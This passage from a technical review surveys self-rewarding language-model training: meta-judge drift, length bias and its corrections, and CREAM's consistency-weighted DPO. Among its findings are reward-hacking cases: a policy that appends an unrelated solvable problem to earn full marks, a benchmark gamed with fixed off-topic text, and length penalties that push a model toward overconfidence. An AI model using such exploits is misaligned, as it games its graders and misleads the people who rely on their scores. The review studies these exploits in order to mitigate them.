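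Arena-Hard gives weaker support. The final scores were 29.1% with the meta-judge (95% confidence interval 26.8–31.2%) and 27.3% without it (25.3–29.5%). These intervals overlap, and the run without the meta-judge was ahead after round 3. GPT-4 graded the answers on both benchmarks. Unlike in Yuan and colleagues' study, no humans compared the policies.

### Whether the judge improved

The method is supposed to work by improving the judge, so the more direct test is to compare the judge's choices with those of GPT-4 and humans. In one test, the original Llama model wrote seven answers to each prompt, the judge picked the answers it scored highest and lowest, and GPT-4 compared the two. A second test measured the judge's agreement with human rankings of 580 Open Assistant answers. The table gives the GPT-4 figures without ties and the human figures with ties counted as half.

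| | Agreement with GPT-4, self-rewarding | Agreement with GPT-4, with meta-judge | Agreement with people, self-rewarding | Agreement with people, with meta-judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before round 1 | 73.51% | 73.51% | 63.20% | 63.20% |
| Round 1 | 59.59% | 68.75% | 63.04% | 57.73% |
| Round 2 | 60.00% | 72.34% | 64.14% | 66.64% |
| Round 3 | 72.68% | 76.80% | 60.23% | 63.35% |
| Round 4 | 78.42% | 79.33% | 61.48% | 62.96% |

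Wu and colleagues emphasise the 12.34-point lead that the judge with the meta-judge held in round 2. By round 4 the lead had shrunk to 0.91 points, or 0.06 with ties counted as half. Both judges got worse in round 1, but the one with the meta-judge lost less, and after its two rounds of judge training it was still slightly below where it had started. It passed that level only in rounds 3 and 4, when it was training on answers alone. The judge that had never trained on judgments improved even faster over those two rounds.

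Meta-judging therefore seems to have reduced an early decline. Even this conclusion is tentative, because each judge picked its own pairs for GPT-4 to compare, and pairs of answers that differ widely in quality are easier to judge.

A third test gave every judge the same 170 pairs, on which GPT-4 had reached the same verdict whichever answer came first. In this test, the judge trained with the meta-judge kept its lead through round 4, when it agreed with GPT-4 on 59.54% of untied pairs, compared with 53.12% for the judge trained without it. But guessing would get 50%, and with so few pairs, chance could move either figure by about 7 points. Wu and colleagues also say that the judge improved little on answers it hadn't written.

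Over four rounds, the model's agreement with human rankings peaked in round 2 and ended slightly below its starting point. This is the only measure here that doesn't depend on GPT-4.

### How the meta-judge drifted

The meta-judge received no training of its own, but it changed because it shares its weights with the policy and the judge. Wu and colleagues measured how much it changed between the first and second rounds.

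| How often the meta-judge preferred | Round 1 | Round 2 |
|---|---|---|
| The judgment with the higher score | 63.04% | 97.68% |
| The judgment placed first | 43.92% | 68.11% |
| The judgment placed first, when both gave the same score | 47.79% | 87.75% |

By round 2, most of the meta-judge's verdicts could be predicted without reading the judgments, by picking the one with the higher score, or the first one if the scores were equal. The meta-judge was supposed to check how well each judgment applied the rubric, and awarding more points doesn't mean a judgment applied it better.

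The position correction does not address the preference for high scores, and the choice of answers makes that preference more damaging. Step 1 picks the answers whose scores vary most, so the best- and worst-rated judgments usually differ in score. If the judgment with the higher score wins nearly every comparison, DPO mostly teaches the judge to give higher scores.

The judge became more generous as it was trained. Wu and colleagues had successive versions of the judge grade answers from the original Llama model, and the average score rose from 4.1 to above 4.7 after two rounds of judge training. Because the answers came from the same model each time, the rise must have come from the judge.

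Generous scoring causes ties because the scale stops at five and scores bunch near the top. Without that cap, a judge that added half a point to everything would still rank answers in the same order. The judge preserved some distinctions by awarding 4.5, 4.75 and 4.9, although the rubric allows only whole points. Wu and colleagues still list score saturation as a limitation of their method, and they say that the remaining position bias hindered further improvement in round 3. Rounds 3 and 4 trained only the policy, so the evidence for training a judge this way covers two rounds.

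### Whether a second level of judging adds anything

The meta-judge is likely to share the judge's systematic errors, because it has the same weights and receives no new evidence about the answer. This is a general reason to doubt that a model can correct its own grading this way.

The judge described earlier adds 0.2 points for every 100 words. When it grades a 400-word answer of true quality 3.8 eleven times, its scores scatter around 4.6, but one of them is 3.9, which is close to the true quality. A meta-judge with the same bias toward length would rate 4.6 as about right and reject the 3.9 as too harsh. Training on its choices would make the judge more consistent but not more accurate, and averaging the eleven scores already removes most of the scatter.

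The usual reply is that judging a judgment may be easier than making one. A written judgment contains specific claims, such as that the third step of a proof divides by zero. A model might overlook that error when reading the proof but confirm it once it has been pointed out. If so, meta-judging could draw on knowledge that the model has but doesn't reliably use when grading, without outside information.

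In *Scalable Oversight for Superhuman AI via Recursive Self-Critiquing*, Wen, Lou and colleagues (2025) first tested the idea on people. Their 32 participants answered multiple-choice exam questions, critiqued pairs of other people's answers, or judged pairs of critiques, and gave their own final answer each time. On school mathematics, accuracy was 66% for people answering directly, 83% when critiquing answers and 91% when judging critiques.

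Much of this gain comes from using more people's work. Compared with a majority vote among ordinary critiques that took the same total effort, judging critiques had an advantage of 4 points in mathematics and 0 to 3 points in the other four subjects. The critiques also came from different people, who make different mistakes. A model grading its own judgments has less of that variety.

Language models did worse at the same task. In most settings, they struggled to beat their original answers with critiques or critiques of critiques. On difficult questions, Qwen2.5-14B reached the right answer 55.7% of the time when one of the two critiques it was given was right, but 1.6% of the time when both were wrong. The second case matters most for drift, because a systematic error puts the same mistake into every judgment. These models had no special training in critique, though, and Wen and colleagues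 think such training might help.

Rahman, Gorantla and colleagues (2025) found in *ScalePRM* that self-critique can help. They had the model Qwen3-32B check mathematical solutions step by step without the correct answers, and trained a smaller judge on its checks. They tested the judge against experts' annotations using an F1 score, which combines its accuracy on correct and flawed solutions.

| How the training checks were made | Judge's F1 score |
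|---|---|
| A single check | 63.9 |
| A check that the model then critiqued and revised | 65.8 |
| Sixteen checks, with a majority vote on each step | 67.5 |
| A single check by a model that could see the correct answer | 66.4 |

Having the model review its own check raised its score by about 2 points. Voting raised the score more, but it required sixteen checks, while self-critique needed only three steps. When self-critique was added to a vote on the final verdict, this judge's score rose from 66.6 to 66.9, but the score of a version that wrote out its reasons fell from 65.0 to 63.7.

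A policy can still exploit a more accurate judge. When Rahman and colleagues rewarded a policy using judges trained on the voted checks, it learned to append an unrelated problem that it could already solve. The judges gave these responses full marks while accuracy on the real problems fell to near zero. Strict rules on answer format stopped this particular exploit.

### Later judges that train on judgments

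Work since 2024 still trains models on judgments, but the model usually no longer chooses which judgment is better. *FairJudge* (2026) also uses DPO on pairs of judgments, but the preferred judgment comes from a stronger teacher model and the rejected one from the current judge or a weaker one. The judge therefore can't teach itself to give higher scores by preferring its own generous judgments, though it can pick up the teacher's biases.

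According to *Training LLM Judges from Language Feedback via Position-Selective Self-Distillation* (2026), the dominant method for training judges is now reinforcement learning on labelled pairs of answers. The judge earns a reward of 1 when its verdict matches the label and 0 when it doesn't. The label replaces the meta-judge, and a model's preference for high scores or first position can't change it.

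Several of these projects target position bias. Xu, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *J4R*, devised a training algorithm to make judges robust to it. *J1* (2025) reports that judges which score one answer at a time are less affected. Grading one judgment at a time would also suit a meta-judge, since there would be no first or second place, but it would not affect the preference for high scores.

Methods that still have models judge judgments have made less progress on bias. The survey *Meta-Judging with Large Language Models* (Silva, Mendes and Gonçalo Oliveira, 2026) describes a 2025 study by Ma and colleagues in which a meta-judge either picked the best of several judgments or merged them into one. The meta-judge was about as biased as a single judge, though its position bias was modestly lower. The survey lists biases that models share as an open problem.

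The most successful example comes from mathematics. In *DeepSeekMath-V2*, Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025) trained a verifier to list the flaws in a proof and score it 0, 0.5 or 1. They saw that a verifier rewarded only for matching experts' scores could invent flaws and still earn the full reward. So they had mathematicians rate a sample of its analyses and trained a meta-verifier on those ratings. They then multiplied the verifier's reward for an accurate score by the meta-verifier's rating of its analysis.

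The average rating of the analyses rose from 0.85 to 0.96, and the scores were no less accurate. But the meta-verifier supplied both the training reward and these ratings, so some of the rise could be due to overoptimisation. *AdvancedMathBench* (2026) describes a stricter arrangement, in which a meta-verifier checks each analysis against an expert's annotations of the proof.

Shao and colleagues found self-judging just as unreliable as Zhou did. When they asked the model to write a proof and assess it in the same response, it tended to rate the proof correct even when the separate verifier easily found flaws. They changed the reward so that 76% depended on the proof and 24% on an honest, well-argued self-assessment. A worthless proof can therefore earn 0.24 if the model rates it worthless, but earns nothing if the model rates it perfect.

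Shao and colleagues later used the meta-verifier to replace human labelling. The verifier analyses each new proof many times, and the meta-verifier votes on whether the reported flaws are real. If enough of the analyses that gave the lowest score are upheld, the proof gets that score. This process supplied all the labels in the last two training rounds, and the researchers say that the labels they spot-checked agreed well with experts' judgments. Experts gave the final model's proofs 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam, an undergraduate mathematics competition.

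This supports the claim that checking a judgment can be easier than making one, at least when the judgment points to a specific flaw in a proof and experts have first shown the meta-verifier what a good analysis looks like. But the procedure is better at rejecting false alarms than at finding missed errors. If no analysis reports a flaw, the meta-verifier has nothing to check, and the proof gets full marks.

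## Controlling answer length

A judge's bias toward longer answers is the easiest of its biases to detect, because a program can count characters without evaluating an answer's quality. The bias also compounds. In the original loop of Yuan and colleagues, answers more than doubled in length over two rounds. Researchers have tried to control length when choosing the preference pairs, when computing the reward, and in the loss that trains the policy.

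### Choosing the preference pairs

The ordinary loop pairs the highest-scoring answer with the lowest-scoring one. *Meta-Rewarding Language Models* instead treats answers with similar scores as equally good and chooses among them by length. Let $S_{\max}$ and $S_{\min}$ be the best and worst scores for a prompt, and let $\rho$ be a number from 0 to 1. The top tier holds every answer scoring at least $(1-\rho)S_{\max}+\rho S_{\min}$, and the bottom tier holds every answer scoring at most $(1-\rho)S_{\min}+\rho S_{\max}$. The shortest answer in the top tier becomes the chosen one, and the longest in the bottom tier becomes the rejected one.

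Suppose the scores run from 3.0 to 4.8 and $\rho$ is 0.4. The top tier starts at $0.6\times4.8+0.4\times3.0=4.08$, and the bottom tier ends at $0.6\times3.0+0.4\times4.8=3.72$. The highest-scoring answer has 2,600 characters, and another answer scores 4.2 with 1,500. The lowest-scoring answer has 1,200 characters, and another scores 3.6 with 2,400. Selecting by score alone would make the chosen answer 1,400 characters longer than the rejected one. Under the rule, the answer scoring 4.2 is chosen and the one scoring 3.6 is rejected, so the chosen answer is 900 characters shorter.

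The drawback is a weaker signal. In this example, the score gap within the pair shrinks from 1.8 to 0.6, and it could be as small as 0.36. The smaller the gap, the more likely it is that the judge ranked the two answers in the wrong order. At $\rho=0.5$ the tiers meet, and above that they overlap, so the chosen answer could have a lower score than the rejected one.

Wu and colleagues tested the rule by repeating round 4 of their self-rewarding run, the one without the meta-judge, at several settings.

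| Setting in round 4 | Length-controlled win rate | Raw win rate | Average length, in characters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before round 4 | 34.87% | 34.59% | 1,967 |
| $\rho=0$ (no length control) | 34.68% | 36.11% | 2,063 |
| $\rho=0.1$ | 35.49% | 35.37% | 2,005 |
| $\rho=0.3$ | 35.83% | 31.95% | 1,806 |
| Plain cut-off at 2,500 characters | 32.90% | 33.33% | 1,982 |

As $\rho$ rises, answers get shorter and the raw win rate falls by about 4 points. The length-controlled rate rises by only about 1 point, which could easily be chance on 805 prompts. The rule therefore did more to stop the growth in length than to improve the answers. The plain cut-off lowered both win rates, even though its answers were about as long as those with $\rho=0.1$, possibly because a cut-off removes good long answers while the judge can still favour the longest of the rest.

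The right value of $\rho$ also changed between runs. In the run with the meta-judge, round 4 produced answers of 2,212 characters with no length control, 2,127 at $\rho=0.3$ and 2,003 at $\rho=0.4$. Holding length at about 2,000 characters required a $\rho$ four times as high as in the run without the meta-judge. Tuning $\rho$ kept average length between 1,940 and 2,064 characters through all four rounds of both runs, but someone outside the training loop had to watch the lengths and make the adjustments.

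A separate judge can also be biased toward longer answers. When Wu and colleagues let Starling-RM-34B, a larger reward model, pick the pairs, the length-controlled win rate after one round was 24.63%, compared with 27.85% for their own method. They suspect that Starling's preference for length caused the lower rate.

### Penalising length in the reward

Chen and colleagues put the penalty in the reward itself. Their method, DICE, has no written judgments. It starts from a model that has already had one round of DPO and subtracts a length penalty from the reward that the DPO formula implies:

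$$r(x,y)=\beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}-\alpha|y|,$$

where $\pi_\theta$ is the latest model, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the model before it, $|y|$ is the answer's length in characters, and $\alpha$ is the cost per character. The model writes 16 answers to each prompt, and those with the highest and lowest rewards form the pair.

A search then finds the $\alpha$ that makes chosen and rejected answers equally long on average. Without a penalty, chosen answers in the first round were 1,031 characters longer than rejected ones. With $\alpha=0.023$, they were 21 characters shorter. The search only requires counting characters, so it can be repeated each round without testing the trained model.

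The table shows the effect after one round on Zephyr-7B, an open model that started with a length-controlled win rate of 12.69%. All the training pairs came from the model's own rewards.

| Penalty $\alpha$ | Length-controlled win rate | Raw win rate | Average length |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 13.32% | 15.37% | 2,570 |
| 0.023 | 18.88% | 19.31% | 2,109 |
| 0.046 | 14.40% | 9.08% | 876 |

The length penalty accounts for most of the gain here, and its effect is much larger than that of $\rho$. Doubling the penalty cut answers to a third of their unpenalised length and removed most of the benefit.

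The full method also mixed in some of the original preference data. Over two rounds, it raised the length-controlled win rate from 12.69% to 20.71% for Zephyr and from 18.20% to 27.55% for a Llama 3 model. But the Llama model's raw win rate rose more, from 15.50% to 30.99%, and ended above the length-controlled rate. That suggests length was again helping it win, even though the penalty had balanced the pairs. Chen and colleagues saw no further improvement after three iterations.

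### Changing the loss

A length term can also go straight into DPO. Park, Ermon and colleagues (2024), in *Disentangling Length from Quality in Direct Preference Optimization*, subtracted $\alpha|y|$ from the reward in the RLHF objective and repeated the derivation of DPO. In the notation used earlier, the loss becomes

$$L(\theta)=-\,\mathbb{E}_{\mathcal D}\Big[\log\sigma\big(\beta\Delta(y_w)-\beta\Delta(y_l)+\alpha|y_w|-\alpha|y_l|\big)\Big],$$

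with length now counted in tokens. The plus sign in front of $\alpha|y_w|$ looks wrong at first, because it seems to reward long chosen answers. In fact it makes the loss on such a pair small from the start, so the pair has little influence on training. With $\alpha=0.01$, a pair whose chosen answer is 100 tokens longer starts with a weight of $\sigma(-1)\approx0.27$, and one whose chosen answer is 100 tokens shorter starts with $\sigma(1)\approx0.73$. The policy therefore learns more from pairs in which the shorter answer won.

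Park and colleagues trained a 2.8-billion-parameter model on human preferences. In the dialogue data, preferred answers averaged 79.6 tokens and rejected ones 75.7, yet ordinary DPO produced answers about twice as long. The length term kept answers close to their original length. When models gave answers of similar length, those trained with the term had win rates up to nearly 20% higher on dialogue and 15% higher on summaries, as judged by GPT-4.

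They also examined the implicit reward, which DICE uses as its judge. It had little or no correlation with length on the human-labelled answers, but length explained 30–46% of its variance on answers from the trained policy, even in models trained with the length term. A self-rewarding loop grades the policy's own answers, so this bias would affect its preference pairs. The experiment covered a single stage of training on fixed data. *Iterative length-regularized DPO*, which the survey *Reasoning Beyond Limits* (2025) describes, applies a length penalty over repeated rounds, but with a separate reward model as the judge.

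Another remedy is to average over tokens. DPO adds up the change in log-probability across an answer, so an answer with 400 tokens that each gain 0.01 contributes 4, and one with 200 such tokens contributes 2. *Limite 1B* (2026), a technical report on a small language model, divides each sum by the answer's length, which gives 0.01 for both answers.

A judge can also prefer short answers. *Grounding Language Models in Speech Does Not Fix "AI Flavor"* (2026) tried to make a model sound more conversational. The judge chose the shorter answer in 68% of the pairs on which its verdicts agreed, and DPO made the model's answers much shorter. Balancing lengths across the whole data set did not help, because DPO learns from the difference within each pair. Answers still shrank to 170 characters when the two lengths in every pair were within 30 characters of each other, since the colloquial style that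 the judge liked tends to be brief. Adding a loss term that rewards the model for reproducing the chosen answer worked. At a low weight it brought answers back to 213 characters and kept the style, while a higher weight restored the length but lost the style.

### Growth that a penalty misses

Many recent loops use reinforcement learning instead of DPO. The method is often GRPO, which compares each answer's reward with the average for a group of answers to the same prompt. *SERL* (2025) describes a self-judging system of this general kind, which rewards an answer for beating other answers and gives shorter winners a larger reward.

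A length penalty that compares answers only within a group does not penalise growth shared by the whole group. If every answer becomes 200 characters longer, their relative lengths and penalties stay the same. *Consistency Is Not Validity* (2026) studied a model that trained on its own ratings of moral arguments. The judge favoured longer answers within each group, and a length penalty almost exactly cancelled this preference, but answers still grew longer. The judge also rewarded phrases that signal a firm stance, which tended to appear in longer answers.

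A fixed reference length can help keep answers from growing during training. For the corporate assistant in *From Production Traffic to Post-Training* (2026), DPO raised average length from 1,388 to 2,064 tokens on one benchmark. GRPO with a separate reward model worsened the problem because the policy learned to add its own questions and answer them. The developers then scaled each reward by comparing the answer's length with that of another model's answer to the same prompt. Training cannot change that reference length, so it provides a small safeguard against drift. They also limited how far the policy moved from its starting point.

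Without such limits, answers can keep growing until they hit a hard cap. *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) reports runs in which average answer length rose from about 1,900 tokens on legal questions and 2,400 on financial ones to about 4,900, just short of the 5,000-token limit. This happened with every judge, including one that was the same model as the policy. By the end, between 35% and 96% of answers were cut off at the limit. It isn't possible to tell from the paper's data how much of the added length was useful detail and how much was padding.

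A hard limit on the length of the final answer is cruder but harder to get around. In *Training AI Co-Scientists Using Rubric Rewards* (2025), a frozen copy of the starting model graded research plans against a checklist, and the plans quickly grew longer. A longer plan is more likely to touch on more checklist items, so some of this growth would have happened even with an unbiased judge. The researchers didn't limit the length of the model's reasoning, but they penalised any final plan that exceeded a strict length limit.

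Rewarding a particular length is riskier than setting a limit. *A Sovereign, Indic-First, Reasoning Model* (2026) describes training against a judge that could not see the policy's hidden reasoning, where a length bonus drove that reasoning to zero. The report warns that a policy rewarded for a target length moves towards that length whether or not the task needs it. It recommends penalising length only outside a permitted range.

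### What the length-controlled win rate corrects

Most of these results rely on a benchmark correction by Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues (2024), in *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval*. They fit a regression that predicts the probability that GPT-4 Turbo prefers model $m$'s answer to the baseline $b$'s on prompt $x$:

$$P=\sigma\Big(\theta_m-\theta_b+\phi\,\tanh\frac{\ell_m-\ell_b}{s}+(\psi_m-\psi_b)\gamma_x\Big).$$

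The $\theta$ terms are each model's general strength, $\ell_m$ and $\ell_b$ are the lengths of the two answers, and $s$ is the standard deviation of the length difference. $\phi$ measures how much length matters for this model, and the last term accounts for the prompt's difficulty. Because $\tanh$ levels off, increasing an already large length difference has little further effect. To get the corrected win rate, Dubois and colleagues set the length term to zero and average the predictions over all 805 prompts.

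Suppose the strength term is −0.8, the length term is +0.4, and the prompt-difficulty term is zero. The raw prediction is $\sigma(-0.4)\approx40\%$, and the corrected one, which drops the length term, is $\sigma(-0.8)\approx31\%$, so length accounts for nine percentage points of the raw win rate.

The correction removes most of the effect of answer length. When Dubois and colleagues told GPT-4 Turbo to be concise or to be detailed, its raw win rate against its own ordinary answers ranged from 22.9% to 64.3%, while the corrected rate ranged from 41.9% to 51.6%. For Claude 2.1, the corrected rate still varied from 18.2% to 30.3%, perhaps because its short answers left out useful material. Across 38 models, the correction raised the rank correlation with Chatbot Arena, a public site where people vote between anonymous answers, from 0.94 to 0.98.

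Length control removes only the influence of length and leaves GPT-4's other biases in the score. *Cheating Automatic LLM Benchmarks* (2024) reached a length-controlled win rate of 86.5% by using the same text, unrelated to the prompts, for every answer. No ordinary training run would produce that text, but the result shows how far the score can depart from quality even when length is controlled.

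The benchmark doesn't test the judge inside the loop either. In Wu and colleagues' experiment, the corrected win rate rose even though the judge ended up no closer to human rankings. A good corrected score is evidence that the policy didn't win by length alone, but the self-judge may still be inaccurate.

### Other habits that replace length

Length is correlated with other features that judges reward, so a length penalty can push the policy towards those features instead. Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) observed this in *Reward Bias Substitution*. They trained Llama-3.2-3B with GRPO against a fixed reward model, using no length penalty, a moderate one or a strong one, and ran each setting four times.

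| Measure | No penalty | Strong penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Average length, in tokens | 204 | 170 |
| Confidence the model expressed | 0.80 | 0.84 |
| How well confidence separated right answers from wrong (0.5 is chance) | 0.72 | 0.65 |
| Accuracy on TriviaQA, open factual questions | 0.56 | 0.41 |

Without the penalty, confidence and accuracy stayed at the untrained model's level, so the penalty caused the change. Lamparth and colleagues attribute this to the penalty discouraging caveats, which take up words, and to reward models tending to score the more confident text highly. The brevity itself may also have reduced accuracy somewhat, but the experiment doesn't isolate that effect. Multiple-choice accuracy on MMLU did not change, so anyone who checked only length and MMLU would have judged the penalty a success.

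A length penalty could also favour sycophancy. The same researchers collected 14,375 answers from eight models to people whom Reddit users had judged to be in the wrong, and answers that took the person's side were about 125 characters shorter than the others. In the training runs, however, the penalty did not significantly change sycophancy.

A length correction can also reduce bias on average while leaving it among answers to the same prompt. Lamparth and colleagues retested a published correction on five reward models, and it cut the average correlation between length and reward on AlpacaEval from 0.316 to 0.037. But among answers to the same prompt, four of the models now favoured shorter answers, and three of those four had a stronger length bias than before, regardless of its original direction. On GSM8K, the same four favoured longer answers more than before. DICE also balances length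 on average, so similar biases could remain within its prompts.

Lamparth and colleagues prove that no score on a fixed set of answers can distinguish a correction that removes a judge's bias from one that moves it elsewhere, even if the test includes each answer's true quality. The same corrected judge can help one starting policy and harm another. To tell whether a correction works, researchers have to train a policy, or at least select its best answers, with and without the correction and compare the results on several features. None of the 30 published remedies that Lamparth and colleagues surveyed came with this evidence.

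Formatting is an obvious feature to track. *From Lists to Emojis* (2024) found that people, GPT-4 and leading reward models favour lists, bold text, links and emojis, and that repeated rounds of DPO exploit this because formatting is easier to change than quality. In *Judging the Judges*, four of five judge models preferred an answer with markdown formatting 73–97% of the time, compared with 57% for people, though the human figure comes from only two people rating 30 pairs. Length still seems to matter more. In *WorldPM* (2025), a study of large preference models, controlling for length changed the results more than controlling for markdown did.

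A judge can keep learning without becoming more biased toward style. In *J-Zero* (2026), a judge trained alongside the policy improved most on pairs in which the better answer was the plainer one.

*Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties* (2026) describes a way to look for new flaws during training. A language model reads groups of high- and low-scoring answers and looks for flaws that only the high-scoring ones share, skipping those already penalized. Each flaw it finds can be the basis for a new penalty. In a self-rewarding loop, the search would need a model other than the policy, because the policy shares the judge's biases.

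## Weighting preference labels by agreement between rounds

A program can measure length bias, but it can't measure most of a judge's other errors so directly, so a loop without outside labels needs another way to tell how far to trust its own preference pairs. One way is to compare the current model's rankings with those of the previous version. If the two rank the same answers differently, at least one of them is wrong or the answers are too close to call. *CREAM* (Wang, He and colleagues, 2024) builds this comparison into the training loss, so that the next model learns the labels less firmly when the two versions disagree.

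### From probabilities to a consistency rate

CREAM doesn't use written judgments, because models of about 7 billion parameters are poor at them. When Wang and colleagues ran an ordinary self-rewarding loop with written judgments on Llama-3, average accuracy fell from 80.24% to 77.17% in two rounds. They use the reward implied by the DPO formula instead, as DICE does. In round $t$, the reward for answer $y$ to prompt $x$ is

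$$r_t(x,y)=\log\pi_t(y\mid x)-\log\pi_0(y\mid x),$$

where $\pi_t$ is the current model and $\pi_0$ is the model before any of the training. An answer gets a high reward if training has made it more probable. DICE compares each model with the one before it, whereas CREAM always compares with the same starting model, so its reward reflects all the training so far.

Each round has five steps:

1. The current model writes five answers to each prompt.
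2. The current model's rewards put the five answers in order.
3. The previous model's rewards put the same five answers in order.
4. A program measures how far the two rankings agree.
5. The answers that the current model ranks first and last become the preference pair.

In the first round, the previous model is the starting model itself, whose reward would be zero for every answer, so Wang and colleagues instead rank answers by the log-probability that model assigns to each.

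The measure in step 4 is Kendall's tau, a standard statistic for comparing two rankings. Five answers make ten pairs. Tau is the number of pairs that both rankings put in the same order, minus the number that they put in opposite orders, divided by ten. It runs from −1 for reversed rankings to 1 for identical ones. The consistency rate rescales tau to run from 0 to 1:

$$C=\frac{1+\tau}{2},$$

averaged over all the prompts in the round. If the two models agree on 7 of the 10 pairs, $\tau=(7-3)/10=0.4$ and $C=0.7$. $C$ is therefore just the share of pairs on which the two models agree, and two unrelated rankings would give 0.5 on average.

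### Training on a label and its reverse

CREAM trains on every preference pair twice, once in the order that the current model chose and once in the opposite order. The first copy has weight $C$ and the reversed copy has weight $1-C$. Let $m=\beta\Delta(y_w)-\beta\Delta(y_l)$ be the margin between the chosen and the rejected answer, the quantity inside the DPO loss. The loss on a pair is then

$$L=-C\log\sigma(m)-(1-C)\log\sigma(-m).$$

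Its slope with respect to the margin is $\sigma(m)-C$. The loss is lowest where the slope is zero, at $\sigma(m)=C$, which gives

$$m^*=\log\frac{C}{1-C}.$$

At $C=0.7$ the best margin is $\log(0.7/0.3)\approx0.85$. If the margin grows beyond that, training on the pair shrinks it again. Ordinary DPO corresponds to $C=1$ and has no such limit, so a pair with the wrong label keeps pushing the policy towards the worse answer, although the push weakens as the margin grows. The best margin increases with agreement. It is zero at $C=0.5$, so the model learns no preference between the two answers, and 2.44 at $C=0.92$.

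Weighting labels by agreement between rounds is a form of label smoothing, a common remedy for unreliable labels. *Two Minds Better Than One* (2025) describes cDPO, an existing version of DPO that trains towards a target probability slightly below 1. CREAM uses the same loss but measures the target again each round.

Giving each pair less weight would not have the same effect, because it would only slow training, and the loss would still have no best margin. Wang and colleagues tested this on Llama-3. After two rounds, average accuracy was 81.32% with pairs at a quarter of their usual weight, 80.71% at full weight, and 83.37% with CREAM.

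The derivation has a slip and a gap. Wang and colleagues start by adding a term to the DPO loss that pulls every margin towards zero, with a weight of $\lambda$, and show that the result equals the loss above with

$$C=\frac{1+\lambda}{1+2\lambda}.$$

The paper says that $C$ is 0 when $\lambda$ is 0, but the formula gives 1. The formula must be right, because without the extra term the loss should be ordinary DPO. The error probably comes from the proof in the appendix, which swaps the two weights and defines $C$ as $\lambda/(1+2\lambda)$.

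The formula never gives a $C$ below 0.5, however large $\lambda$ is, but the measured rate can fall as low as 0. When $C$ is below 0.5, the best margin is negative, and the loss trains the model to prefer the answer it ranked last. This may have happened with Llama-3. For the models before and after the first round, one of the paper's tables gives an average $C$ of 0.73 and another gives 0.39, which would make the best margin −0.45. Wang and colleagues consider 0.39 acceptable and say that it would not make training rely heavily on reversed labels, but the reversed copy of each pair would have the larger weight. They also report 0.39 for the unprotected loop, so a table may contain the wrong number.

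### Accuracy after two rounds

Wang and colleagues first trained each model on about 3,400 human-written examples from Open Assistant. They then ran two rounds of preference training on prompts from Open Assistant and from the training sets of five tasks: two sets of ARC science questions, OpenBookQA (elementary science), SIQA (social situations) and GSM8K. They discarded the answers from these training sets. They measured accuracy on held-out questions from the same five tasks. These questions have fixed answers, so length and style could not affect the scores, as they could in the GPT-4 comparisons used in most of the experiments on meta-judging and length.

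| Average accuracy after two rounds | Llama-2 | Llama-3 |
|---|---|---|
| Before the first round | 49.35% | 80.24% |
| Ordinary self-rewarding training | 40.08% | 80.71% |
| With a KL-type penalty | 48.08% | 81.81% |
| With the best fixed value of $C$ | 49.95% | 81.29% |
| CREAM | 50.51% | 83.37% |
| With an external reward model | 59.35% | 82.12% |

The KL-type penalty is the squared difference between the two answers' probability ratios, $\pi_\theta/\pi_{\text{ref}}$, so it discourages a wide gap between them. The external reward model is InternLM2, which was trained on preference data. Wang and colleagues also let it use the tasks' correct answers and meant it as an upper bound.

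On Llama-2, the unprotected loop lost 9 points. CREAM prevented this loss for two rounds but gained only about 1 point over the starting model, while training with external labels gained 10. The penalty also prevented most of the loss, so keeping margins small, by whatever method, provides much of the protection.

On Llama-3, CREAM gained 3 points and finished ahead of the model trained on labels from the external reward model, InternLM2. This comparison makes CREAM look slightly better than it should, because the externally labelled model had reached 83.09% after the first round and then fell, mainly because its GSM8K score dropped from 80.82% to 76.04%. A model trained on labels that draw on the correct answers can evidently still get worse, perhaps because InternLM2 also has biases that the policy can exploit.

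Measuring $C$ beat the best fixed value by 2 points on Llama-3, but the reason isn't obvious. Wang and colleagues tried 0.7 as a fixed value, which is very close to the 0.73 in one of their tables. CREAM may have done better because it used different values in the two rounds, or the difference may be partly chance, since the table gives one result per setting.

CREAM also led to higher accuracy in two further experiments. On the 13-billion-parameter Llama-2, accuracy rose from 55.41% to 57.46% with CREAM and fell to 49.33% without it. On a Llama-3 model without Meta's instruction training, accuracy rose from 34.52% to 42.67% with CREAM and to 35.55% without it. CREAM also helped when the model graded with written judgments, where accuracy ended at 77.17% without it and 80.59% with it, though the higher figure was barely above the starting point.

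CREAM's $C$ is an average over the whole round, so a pair on which the two models disagree gets the same weight as one on which they agree. This conflicts with the usual explanation that CREAM stops a model from learning unreliable pairs. Wang and colleagues also tried a separate $C$ for each prompt, but accuracy on Llama-3 was lower, at 82.24%. They attribute this to noise, since each prompt's rate is calculated from only ten pairs. The best-supported interpretation is that CREAM sets a sensible level of confidence for the round as a whole but does little to identify bad labels.

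### Later rounds

Wang and colleagues continued the Llama-3 run to the sixth model, which had been through five rounds of training on its own preferences.

| Average accuracy | Ordinary self-rewarding training | CREAM |
|---|---|---|
| Before round 1 | 80.24% | 80.24% |
| Round 1 | 80.99% | 81.72% |
| Round 2 | 80.71% | 83.37% |
| Round 3 | 79.32% | 83.65% |
| Round 4 | 75.55% | 83.08% |
| Round 5 | 68.59% | 82.73% |

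The unprotected loop peaked after round 1 and ended nearly 12 points below where it started. An experiment of the usual two rounds would have missed most of this decline, because the loop was still above its starting point after round 2. CREAM peaked after round 3 and had lost 0.9 points by round 5. Wang and colleagues call this convergence. For a user, it means that training beyond round 3 brings little benefit but also does little harm.

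This is one of the longest tests of any safeguard for self-rewarding training, and scoring against exact answers makes it more trustworthy than a rising win rate. However, it covers only one model, and the method's developers ran it themselves. Agreement also fell during the slow decline at the end. $C$ was 0.92 between the models after rounds 1 and 2, then 0.87 and 0.89, and 0.81 between the last two. The run stops too early to tell whether the decline and the drop in agreement would have continued.

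### A bias that both models share

Agreement between two models is evidence of accuracy only if they tend to make different mistakes. Successive rounds of one model have nearly the same parameters, so they are likely to make the same mistakes. For example, if both add 0.2 points for every 100 words, like the judge described earlier, they both rank a long answer above a slightly better short one. CREAM counts this shared error as agreement and gives the wrong label more weight in training.

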